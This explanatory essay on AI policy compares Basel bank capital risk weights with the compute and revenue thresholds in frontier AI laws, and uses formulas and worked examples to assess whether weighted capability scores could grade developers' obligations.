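# Risk-weighting AI capabilities: what bank capital rules teach about graded obligations

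## Bank capital requirements and AI capability thresholds: the background

Bank capital requirements make a bank's owners put up part of the money it lends, and a larger part when the lending is riskier. Under most rules for advanced AI, a developer's duties instead begin when a model crosses a capability threshold, which is a level of ability or a stand-in for it, such as the amount of computation used in training. Bank regulators have graded obligations by risk since 1988, and some banks have found ways to appear safer under the rules than they are. That record is the best available evidence on whether AI law could grade its obligations too.

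### What bank capital is for

A bank funds its loans mainly with deposits and other borrowing. The rest is the bank's capital, which comes from its owners as shares and retained profits and equals the value of what the bank owns minus what it owes. Capital takes losses first. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, using $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. If borrowers default on $5 million, the shareholders still have $3 million and every depositor can get their money back. If borrowers default on $10 million, the shareholders lose everything and the bank is $2 million short.

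In the United States, a public safety net covers that shortfall. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for members of Congress, describes its two main parts, which are a federal corporation that insures deposits up to a limit and Federal Reserve loans to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere. Bank owners have a reason to hold very little capital when they keep the profits of good years and an insurer covers the worst losses, so the law sets a minimum.

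The simplest minimum capital requirement is a flat share of everything the bank owns. US regulators tried this in the 1980s, with a requirement of 6% total capital. Under such a rule, $100 of Treasury bonds and $100 of loans to a shaky property company each require $6 of capital. If the bonds bring in $4 a year and the loans $8, the loans earn twice as much for each dollar of capital. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks responded by buying more high-yielding assets and expanding their off-balance-sheet business, which the rule did not count.

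### The capital ratio

The remedy came from the Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland. Its first accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), kept the idea of a minimum ratio and changed what capital is measured against. Each asset first gets multiplied by a risk weight, a percentage meant to reflect how likely the borrower is to fail. The sum of the results is the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the rule is

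$$\frac{\text{capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}} \geq 8\%$$

At least half of that capital had to be shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves, the most solid kind. The accord used only five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%.

Suppose a bank has $100 million in each of four assets: bonds of a rich country's government (weight 0%), loans to banks in rich countries (20%), home mortgages (50%) and loans to companies (100%). Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 50 + 100 = $170 million, so it needs $13.6 million of capital. If it sells the government bonds and lends the money to companies instead, its risk-weighted assets rise to $270 million and its capital requirement rises to $21.6 million. The flat 6% rule would have required $24 million both before and after the sale, even though the bank had taken on more risk.

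The Basel Committee gave three reasons for preferring a weighted ratio. The ratio allowed fairer comparison between countries whose banks hold different assets, it could include business off the balance sheet, and it did not discourage banks from holding safe assets. The Committee conceded that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements" and warned that a capital ratio alone can mislead about a bank's strength.

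Three accords have followed the same basic formula. According to the Basel Committee's own history, the first, Basel I, dates to July 1988 and gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach a capital ratio of 8%. Basel II, issued in June 2004, was meant to match the requirement more closely to actual risk. It let banks, with their supervisors' approval, use their own estimates of credit risk in the calculation, as a 1996 amendment had already let them do for trading losses. Banks entered the financial crisis of 2007–09 with too little capital and too little cash. Basel III, agreed in December 2010, required more and better capital, set additional requirements for the largest banks, and added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposure and ignores the risk weights. The Committee completed Basel III in 2017 with an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce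 its requirement.

Basel standards become law only when a country adopts them. The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the Committee has no supranational authority and that its decisions lack legal force. Members promise to write the standards into their own rules and may exceed the minimum, but they have wide discretion in practice. In 2023, US regulators proposed rules for the 2017 part of Basel III that would have raised required capital at large banks by 9%. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the effect of their new proposal, made in March 2026, at 1.6%, and adds that three other recent rules, some proposed and one already final, would more than offset it. Regulators can change either the required ratio or how banks calculate the risk-weighted assets used in it. Under a graded system for AI, they could similarly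 change either the duties attached to a score or how the score is computed.

### What triggers obligations for AI developers today

Most AI laws that single out the most advanced models use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer spends on training. This measure is practical because a developer can estimate compute before training starts and others can verify it, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI. The weakness, the paper adds, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

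The European Union's AI Act has two compute thresholds. The lower one helps decide whether something is a general-purpose model. As Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, the Commission looks for at least 10²³ operations and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video and handle a wide range of tasks. The higher threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still has that figure. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold this classification, and it can change the threshold as technology changes. The aim, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*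 (2024), was to capture the most advanced models, which at that time came from a handful of companies.

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are *large* frontier developers, and most of the duties fall on them.

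New York has moved its RAISE Act closer to California's law. The governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the Act's compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). Illinois followed with SB 315, which uses the same compute figure, according to Michelle Lopes Maldonado's opinion piece for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

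So far none of these state triggers measures what a model can do; developers measure that under safety frameworks they write themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model that reached High needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical also needed them during development. SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to publish such a framework, review it at least once a year, and justify any material change within 30 days. But the law's own triggers are based on compute and revenue, and it leaves developers to define the capability thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

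### The trouble with a single line

A company with $2 billion in revenue whose only model took 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations to train would owe nothing under SB 53. With 2% more compute, the model would have been almost the same, but the company would owe the full set of duties. The table lists the duties on each side of the main thresholds, based on the text of SB 53 and, for Europe, on *EU AI Act*, an unofficial compliance guide.

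| Line | Duties just below | Duties just above |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright compliance, summary of training content | The same, plus model evaluations, assessment and reduction of systemic risk, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity |
| California: 10²⁶ operations, revenue of $500 million or less | None | Short transparency report for each new model, reports of critical incidents within 15 days, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
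| California: 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | None | All of those, plus a published safety framework, published summaries of risk assessments, and regular reports to the state on risks from internal use |

"All or nothing" is a slight exaggeration, as the table shows. Europe imposes some duties for every general-purpose model, and California gives smaller frontier developers a lighter set of duties. But each regime has only two or three tiers, with large jumps between them and no further gradation above the last threshold. A model trained with fifty times the threshold compute falls into the same class as one that barely crosses it.

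This matters for fairness and for incentives. Maldonado considers it unfair that harmless models above the threshold face needless audits and reports, while dangerous models below it face no special duties. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Every large developer of these models would owe the full set of duties.

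Under the 8% rule, a bank of any size that cuts its corporate lending by $1 million reduces its required capital by $80,000, so it always has a modest incentive to reduce risk. Under a compute threshold, a developer slightly above the line can escape every duty by trimming its training run by 2%, while one far above it gains nothing even from a 50% cut. The threshold therefore encourages developers to end up just beneath it, which need not make anyone safer.

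The legislatures seem to have wanted obligations that increase more gradually with risk. According to the findings in both California's law and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, safety will depend on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Neither law has a mechanism that makes developers' duties proportional to those risks.

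There is still a good case for thresholds. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to favour tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. Training compute does well on all three criteria. A score from testing the finished model does badly on the last and probably on the other two.

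Risk weights would not eliminate thresholds either. Graded rules replace one large step with many smaller ones, and some of those are still worth avoiding. The 1988 accord gave a loan to a bank outside the rich countries a weight of 20% if it had a year or less remaining, and 100% if it had more. On a $100 million loan, one extra month could raise the required capital from $1.6 million to $8 million.

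### The proposal, and what could carry a weight

The proposal would replace the single capability threshold with a score. An evaluator would test a model for several abilities that could cause serious harm, multiply each result by a weight, and add up the weighted results. The developer's duties would then grow with the total, as a bank's required capital grows with its risk-weighted assets.

It is less obvious what should be weighed. A model's *ability* is what it can do when testers try hard to bring it out, such as finding software flaws or helping someone make a pathogen. *Deployment* is how people can use that ability. The same model poses different risks when only the developer's staff can run it, when customers reach it through a monitored service, and when anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. The *company* also has relevant features, such as its size, security and record.

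Existing laws mix measures of a model's ability with facts about its deployment or developer. California's SB 53 combines compute, a proxy for ability, with the company's revenue. The EU's criteria for placing a model in the systemic-risk class include benchmark results and the number of users, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, so they cover both ability and deployment. Unlike the other criteria, revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply more than which are dangerous. California's legislature partly acknowledges this in SB 53's findings, which state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

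Combining ability, deployment and company size into one number would hide important differences between models. Suppose a regulator rates each from 0 to 100 and takes the average. A model with a dangerous ability (90), almost no users (10) and a tiny developer (10) scores about 37. So does a weak model (20) with a moderate number of users (45) and a mid-sized developer (45). If someone steals the first model, its low ratings for deployment and company size no longer apply, but its ability is just as dangerous.

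Bank capital rules assign a risk weight to each asset, and Basel III separately requires the largest banks to hold extra capital. The equivalent for AI would be a score that measures only ability. The regulator would consider deployment and the company afterwards, when deciding which duties follow from the score.

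## How a bank risk weight is set

Under Basel I, an asset's risk weight depended mostly on who owed the money. The bank in the table has $500 million of assets and has also promised a company a two-year credit line of $40 million, which the company has not yet drawn on.

| Item | Amount ($m) | Weight | Risk-weighted assets ($m) | Capital at 8% ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and bonds of its own government | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
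| Loans to other banks | 50 | 20% | 10 | 0.8 |
| Home mortgages | 150 | 50% | 75 | 6.0 |
| Loans to companies | 200 | 100% | 200 | 16.0 |
| Undrawn credit line | 40, counted as 20 | 100% | 20 | 1.6 |
| Total | | | 305 | 24.4 |

The Basel Committee converted each promise into an equivalent loan so that it could be included in the total. A credit line of more than a year counted at half its size, a guarantee of someone else's debt at its full size, and short-term trade credit at a fifth of its size. A guarantee from another party could also lower the weight of a bank's own loans. If another rich-country bank guaranteed $50 million of the company loans above, that part would carry the guarantor's 20% weight, and the capital requirement would fall by $3.2 million.

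The $16 million for company loans stays the same whether the borrowers are thriving or close to bankruptcy. The 8% charge seemed "about right on average" when it was new, according to *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (Gordy, 2002). But the weight for companies had the same flaw as the flat 6% rule of the 1980s. As *Bank internal ratings* (Resti, 2016) points out, banks could concentrate on risky companies without holding more capital.

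Basel II offered two replacements. In the standardised approach, regulators still fix the weights but vary them more, in most countries using ratings from credit rating agencies. In the internal models approach, which the Committee calls "internal ratings-based" for loans, the bank puts its own estimates into the Committee's formula.

### The formula for company loans

A bank expects to lose some money on its loans every year. Suppose 1,000 companies each owe a bank $100,000, 1% of them default in an average year, and the bank loses 45% of what each defaulter owes. Its expected loss is $450,000 a year. Banks cover expected losses out of interest and provisions, which are sums set aside for bad loans, and hold capital for years that turn out much worse than average.

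The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out how much worse a year the capital should cover. The starting point is a 1974 model by the economist Robert Merton, in which a company defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes when the debt falls due. Oldrich Vasicek extended the model to a whole portfolio by splitting the change in each company's asset value into two parts:

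$$A_i = \sqrt{R}\,X + \sqrt{1-R}\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $X$ is common to all companies and roughly represents the state of the world economy, while $\varepsilon_i$ is company $i$'s own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation $R$ determines how closely companies rise and fall together. Company $i$ defaults if $A_i$ falls below a threshold, which is set so that the company's average chance of default equals the bank's estimate, PD.

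Now suppose the economy has a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse. The company's chance of default in that year, $D$, is

$$D = N\!\left(\frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\;G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right)$$

where $N(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable comes out below $x$, and $G$ is the inverse of $N$, so that $G(0.999) = 3.09$. The capital requirement $K$, as a share of the loan, is the loss in the terrible year minus the loss in an average one, with an adjustment for the length of the loan:

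$$K = LGD \times (D - PD) \times \frac{1 + (M-2.5)\,b}{1-1.5\,b}$$

$$R = 0.12 + 0.12\,e^{-50\,PD} \qquad b = (0.11852 - 0.05478 \ln PD)^2$$

(The official formula for $R$ also divides by $1-e^{-50}$, which is so close to 1 that the division makes no practical difference.) The risk weight is $12.5 \times K$. Since 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%, taking 8% of the risk-weighted assets gives $K$ times the amount owed.

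| Symbol | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Probability that the borrower defaults within a year | The bank |
| LGD | Loss given default: the share of the debt the bank would fail to recover, in a downturn | The bank in the advanced version, the regulator in the simpler one |
| EAD | Exposure at default: the amount owed at that point, by which the risk weight is multiplied | As for LGD |
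| M | Effective maturity of the loan, in years | As for LGD |
| 0.999 | Confidence level | The Committee |
| R | Correlation between borrowers' asset values | The Committee's formula, from PD |
| b | Strength of the maturity adjustment | The Committee's formula, from PD |

A confidence level of 99.9% means that losses should exceed a bank's capital once in 1,000 years on average. The Committee conceded that this level "might seem rather high". It chose the level to allow for errors in the banks' estimates, and because some of what counted as capital was poor at absorbing losses.

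The correlation runs from 24% for the safest companies down to 12% for the riskiest. Supervisors in the large industrial countries studied records of company defaults and found that weak firms tend to fail because of their own problems, while strong ones mostly fail in a general downturn. They also concluded that small firms depend less on the economy, although the Basel Committee admits that the evidence was not conclusive. The Committee therefore lowered the correlation by up to four percentage points for companies with annual sales below €50 million. Its current rules, in *IRB approach*, keep that reduction and multiply the correlation by 1.25 for loans to very large or unregulated financial firms.

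The maturity adjustment raises the risk weight on longer loans because the borrower's credit has more time to deteriorate. For a company with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, the risk weight is 73% on a one-year loan, 92% at two and a half years and 124% at five.

### The weight at three default rates

The company with a PD of 1% again has an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. Its correlation is 0.12 + 0.12 × 0.607 = 0.193. The threshold $G(0.01)$ is −2.326, so the expression inside $N$ is (−2.326 + 0.439 × 3.090) / 0.898 = −1.079, and $N(-1.079)$ is 0.140. In an average year, one such company in 100 defaults, and in the terrible year 14 do. The extra 13 defaults cost 13% × 45% = 5.86% of the money lent. The maturity adjustment multiplies this by 1.26, which gives a $K$ of 7.39% and a risk weight of 92.3%.

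| PD | Correlation | Default rate in the terrible year | Maturity multiplier | Capital per $100 lent | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23.4% | 3.4% | 1.59 | $2.37 | 29.7% |
| 1% | 19.3% | 14.0% | 1.26 | $7.39 | 92.3% |
| 5% | 13.0% | 28.4% | 1.14 | $11.99 | 149.9% |

The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) lists 29.65%, 92.32% and 149.86% for these cases, all within 0.01 percentage points of the calculated values. It gives 100.95% for a company with a PD of 1.3%, so Basel I's flat 100% was about right for a borrower of that quality. But the flat weight was more than three times the listed weight for the safest company in the table and a third below that for the riskiest.

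### Why the curve is steepest for safe borrowers

A terrible year multiplies the default rate of the safest company in the table by 34, the middle one by 14 and the riskiest by just under six. Risky borrowers have less room to get worse, since no default rate can pass 100%. The correlation and the maturity multiplier are also higher for safe companies. As a result, a change of 0.01 percentage points in PD changes the capital requirement far more for a safe company than for a risky one. Lowering a PD estimate from 0.10% to 0.05% takes ten points off the risk weight. For a borrower at 5%, the same reduction requires lowering the estimate by about one percentage point.

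The proportional saving is also largest for low estimates. Halving an estimate of 0.10% cuts the required capital by 34%, halving 1% cuts it by 25%, and halving 4% cuts it by 18%. Much of the difference comes from the correlation. When an estimate drops from 1% to 0.5%, the correlation rises from 19.3% to 21.3%, which offsets part of the saving, but between 0.10% and 0.05% the correlation barely changes.

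This is awkward for supervisors, because low default rates are the hardest to check. Among 1,000 companies, a bank should see about one default a year if the true PD is 0.10%, and one every two years if it is 0.05%. It could take many years to tell with confidence which figure is right, and on $1 billion of such loans, using the lower one reduces the bank's required capital by $8 million.

Ordinary loans fall on this part of the curve. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German company loans with a median PD of 0.38%. They calculated that raising this median estimate by 22% would raise required capital by 12.5%. They also found that banks had understated default risk, most of all for the safest firms.

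### When weights can simply be added up

A bank computes a risk weight for each loan separately and adds up the results. This is convenient, but the risk a loan poses normally depends on what else the bank holds.

Suppose the United States has a 1-in-500 chance each year of a recession that raises loan losses from 1% to 6%, and Europe independently has the same chance. A bank with only American loans needs capital and provisions equal to 6% of its loans to have a 99.9% chance of surviving any given year. A bank with half its loans on each continent needs only 3.5%, because both recessions strike in the same year only once in 250,000 years. The right weight for an American loan therefore depends on what other loans the bank holds.

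In a 2003 journal article, the Federal Reserve economist Gordy worked out when this problem disappears. If capital must cover losses with a fixed probability, such as 99.9%, a loan's requirement is independent of the rest of the portfolio only when every loan is a tiny share of the total and a single common factor drives all the correlation between borrowers.

With thousands of small loans, the borrowers' individual luck averages out, and total losses depend only on the common factor. If there is just one such factor, a year that is bad for one part of the portfolio is bad for the rest too. The regulator can then work out what the bank would lose on each loan in that year and add up the losses. If there were separate American and European factors, the bank's worst year would depend on its mix of loans.

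Real portfolios never quite meet the small-loan condition. In one of Gordy's calculations, 200 equal loans to A-rated companies needed 0.72% in capital and provisions, twice the 0.36% that would suffice with infinitely many loans. With 1,000 loans, the requirement fell to 0.45%. Because the gap is roughly inversely proportional to the number of loans, a regulator can cover it with a simple surcharge.

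The assumption of a single risk factor, which Gordy calls "empirically untenable", has no similar fix. With only one factor, the model leaves out the extra defaults that a slump confined to Spain would cause there, so a regional lender may hold much too little capital. Gordy still thought the assumption acceptable for the reform then under way, partly because many banks made it in their own models.

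The Basel Committee openly said that it chose the one-factor model because only such models let banks add weights together, not because it thought the model described credit risk best. It set the formula for a well-diversified bank and left supervisors to deal with less diversified banks case by case.

Whether weights can be added also depends on what the capital is meant to achieve. The 99.9% test limits how often losses exceed capital but not the size of the excess, which a deposit insurer has to pay. Gordy therefore tried a rule that caps the average excess. Under this rule, the weights can't be added, even with one factor and infinitely many loans. For a portfolio split equally between A-rated and B-rated loans, adding the separate requirements overstated the correct total by 16%.

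### Weights that came out of negotiation

Other weights depend much less on calculation. The 1988 accord gave a zero weight to the governments of countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich nations, and of a few others with special lending arrangements with the International Monetary Fund. Other governments had a weight of 100%, unless the bank both lent and borrowed in that country's own currency. The Basel Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, a note issued that July, calls the distinction "clearly defined, albeit arbitrary". Every banking association in the member countries had asked for a distinction.

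The Committee had also considered separating claims on a bank's home government from claims on all foreign governments. It rejected this for several reasons. The one it ranked highest was political, since the European Community's members had committed to treating claims on one another's governments alike.

OECD membership was a poor measure of credit risk. When the Committee proposed using credit ratings instead, GlobalCapital's *The Basel Proposals* listed members that stood to lose. They included Greece and Korea, with ratings in the BBB range, and Mexico, rated BB, which is below investment grade. Under the OECD rule, a bank needed no capital to lend to any of these governments, but it needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to even the soundest company.

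Basel II brought in ratings, but it let national regulators set a lower weight for their own government's debt in its own currency. European law went further and gave a zero weight to every member state's debt in that state's domestic currency, which for euro countries means the euro, according to the journal European Economy. No euro country can print the money it owes on its own, though a government's ability to do so is the usual defence of a zero weight. Private holders of Greek bonds took losses when Greece restructured its debt in 2012.

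A paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee's secretariat, attributed the complacent pricing of government debt before 2009 to markets rather than the Basel standards, but still concluded that the zero weight should be dropped. The Committee began a review in January 2015. It came to the view that all government debt carries some risk but also has an important role in banking and the wider economy, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes discussion paper on the regulatory treatment of sovereign exposures* (2017). In December 2017 the Basel Committee (2017) announced that it had reached no consensus and would change nothing. All its members were then using a zero weight for their own governments' bonds, as the Star Tribune editorial *New central bank system is a step forward* (2017) pointed out. The states whose agreement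 was needed for a higher weight would also have paid for it as borrowers.

The 50% weight for mortgages had more evidence behind it. The Basel Committee wrote that home loans had "a very low record of loss in most countries". But its members still bargained over which loans the weight should cover. The first draft included only loans to people who lived in the homes they had bought. This was of little use to countries where most people rent, so the final text added rented housing. One country held out for including other loans secured on property, up to 60% of the property's value.

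Basel II's formula for mortgages has no maturity adjustment and a fixed correlation of 15%. The Committee says the correlations for household lending were "reverse engineered" from supervisors' loss records and the capital that large banks thought they needed, by looking for correlations that would produce similar figures. In the illustrative list, with an LGD of 45%, a mortgage with a PD of 1% has a risk weight of 56%, against 92% for a company loan. At a PD of 5% the two weights are almost equal, and at 10% the mortgage's is higher. By this formula, the blanket discount of 1988 was far too generous to the riskiest home loans.

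### What a defensible weight needs

Company loans are close to the ideal case for a risk weight. Exposure has a natural unit, the dollar owed, so a 50% weight has a clear meaning. The bank can also observe its losses. It knows by the end of the year whether a borrower has defaulted, and it later learns how much it recovered. If the weight was wrong, evidence of the error eventually appears in the bank's accounts.

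It turns up only if there are enough outcomes to count. Resti reports that in 2016 the Committee proposed to withdraw internal models for loans to other banks and the very largest companies, because such borrowers default too rarely to calibrate a model. Even where defaults are common, no one has 1,000 years of data on an economy, so the 99.9% figure is an extrapolation from a few decades of data, using a bell curve that the Committee chose.

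Regulators must also be able to add losses together. They can add losses on a mortgage and a factory because both are measured in dollars, though capital requirements add up exactly only under Gordy's conditions. A regulator who wanted to weight AI capabilities would first have to find a unit for adding help with a cyberattack to help with a pathogen.

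## Building a weighted capability score

Several organisations already combine an AI model's results on many tests into one score. They built these scores to track progress rather than to set legal duties, but their methods show what a regulator would have to decide.

### Three measures in use

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets around the fact that different models have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark (a standard test) together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

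$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\alpha_b (D_b - C_m)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. The resulting scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to those two, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

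The slopes act as weights in this index, though nobody chooses them by hand. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML with a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML, while a model at 140 should score 25% and 39%. Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI but only 39% on WeirdML. If these were its only scores and both tests were equally noisy, its best-fitting capability would be about 148.5, so ARC-AGI counts for far more. A steep slope means that a benchmark is good at separating models of similar ability, but it doesn't measure how much harm that ability could do.

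The choice of benchmarks is also a weighting decision. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions stay the same. They think their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes its weights in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index averages nine evaluations in four categories worth 25% each (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The firm must first put every result on a scale from 0 to 1, and this step can matter as much as the weights. One evaluation, AA-Briefcase, produces Elo ratings like those used in chess. The firm subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5 and, at a weight of 15%, adds 7.5 points to the index. Dividing by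 1,000 instead would double the effect of each Elo point on the index without changing the 15% weight.

These weights change quickly. In the list that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, tests with no counterpart in version 5.0.1 made up 54% of the index, and they included the test with the largest weight. Such changes are reasonable in a product comparison, but a developer that had planned its legal compliance around the June score would have grounds to complain.

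The independent evaluator METR uses a more intuitive unit, human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

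Here $t$ is the time a human needs, and $\beta$ is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at a third of four-hour tasks.

Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but the same proportional increase in hours can reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

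The horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at ten hours might really be at four or 23. METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake in its analysis had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

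METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons for other valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### General ability and dangerous ability

A high score on any of these measures shows that a model is broadly capable, or good at software, which is relevant to danger because abilities tend to rise together. In Ho and colleagues' data, a single capability number for each model explained on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also tracked METR's time horizons closely.

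But some models have unusual strengths. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. A regulator relying on the ECI could therefore miss a model trained mainly on virology.

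None of the nine evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index is a dedicated test of hacking or of help with biological weapons. The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI with 34 more (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). Epoch AI concluded from about fifteen cyber benchmarks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a break-in. An early version of that model has a Cyber ECI but no general one.

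The 50% success rate used for time horizons is also the wrong standard for some dangers. A hacker who can try a hundred times may need a model to succeed only 1% of the time, while someone following a long laboratory procedure may need every step to work. METR (2026) estimates that measuring horizons at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty tasks among them. Measuring rare successes would presumably be about as demanding.

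### Sum, product or highest value

Suppose a regulator uses good tests to rate models from 0 to 100 on four abilities: helping to make biological weapons, attacking computers, doing AI research, and working for long periods without supervision. It gives each ability a weight of 25%. The product in the table uses each rating as a fraction, so 50 becomes 0.5.

| Model | Biology | Cyber | AI research | Autonomy | Weighted sum | Product | Highest value |
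|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.06 | 50 |
| Biology specialist | 95 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 50 | 0.04 | 95 |
| Leader in everything | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0.81 | 95 |

Under the weighted sum, the generalist and the biology specialist have the same duties, although only the specialist might be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. This is the compensation problem, where the specialist's weakness in three abilities cancels out its extreme strength in the fourth.

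A heavier weight on biology would leave specialists in other abilities underrated. To give the biology specialist a score of 80, the regulator would have to raise the biology weight to 75%, leaving just over 8% for each of the other abilities. A cyber specialist, with 95 for cyber and 35 for everything else, would then score 40, ten points below the generalist.

Multiplying the ratings is worse in this example, because it ranks the specialist below the generalist. Multiplication is right when an attacker needs every ability at once. Epoch points out that a cyberattack requires both finding a weakness and writing an exploit for it. If the two steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each half the time completes 25% of attacks. A model that finds 90% of weaknesses but exploits only 10% of them completes 9%, even though its average is also 50%. But biology and hacking are different routes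 to harm, so being bad at one does not reduce the risk a model poses through the other.

Taking the highest value catches both specialists. But it gives the biology specialist and the leader in everything the same score, so a developer whose model is already at 95 in biology faces no extra duties as its other abilities rise from 35 to 95.

Ability points don't measure losses the way a bank's dollars do, so a rise from 80 to 95 in biology may matter far more than a rise from 35 to 50. Epoch similarly notes that although the ECI is meant to be linear in capability, other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

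The regulator could first convert each rating into expected harm and then add up the harms. If harm rises tenfold with every 20 points, on the same curve for all four abilities, the biology specialist is 45 times as dangerous as the generalist. If it rises tenfold with every 40 points, the specialist is less than four times as dangerous. The shape of this curve would probably affect a model's duties more than any change to the weights.

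### Mehta's three metrics

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, has worked out an AI counterpart to risk-weighted assets in some detail. His proposal covers models that developers use internally, for research or in their own products' development, where he thinks oversight is weakest. It has three metrics, and the main one is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

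$C$ is the model's effective training compute. $A$ is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. $R$ is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect if it behaved badly, where 1 is the most widely deployed model. Mehta compares the result to a blast radius.

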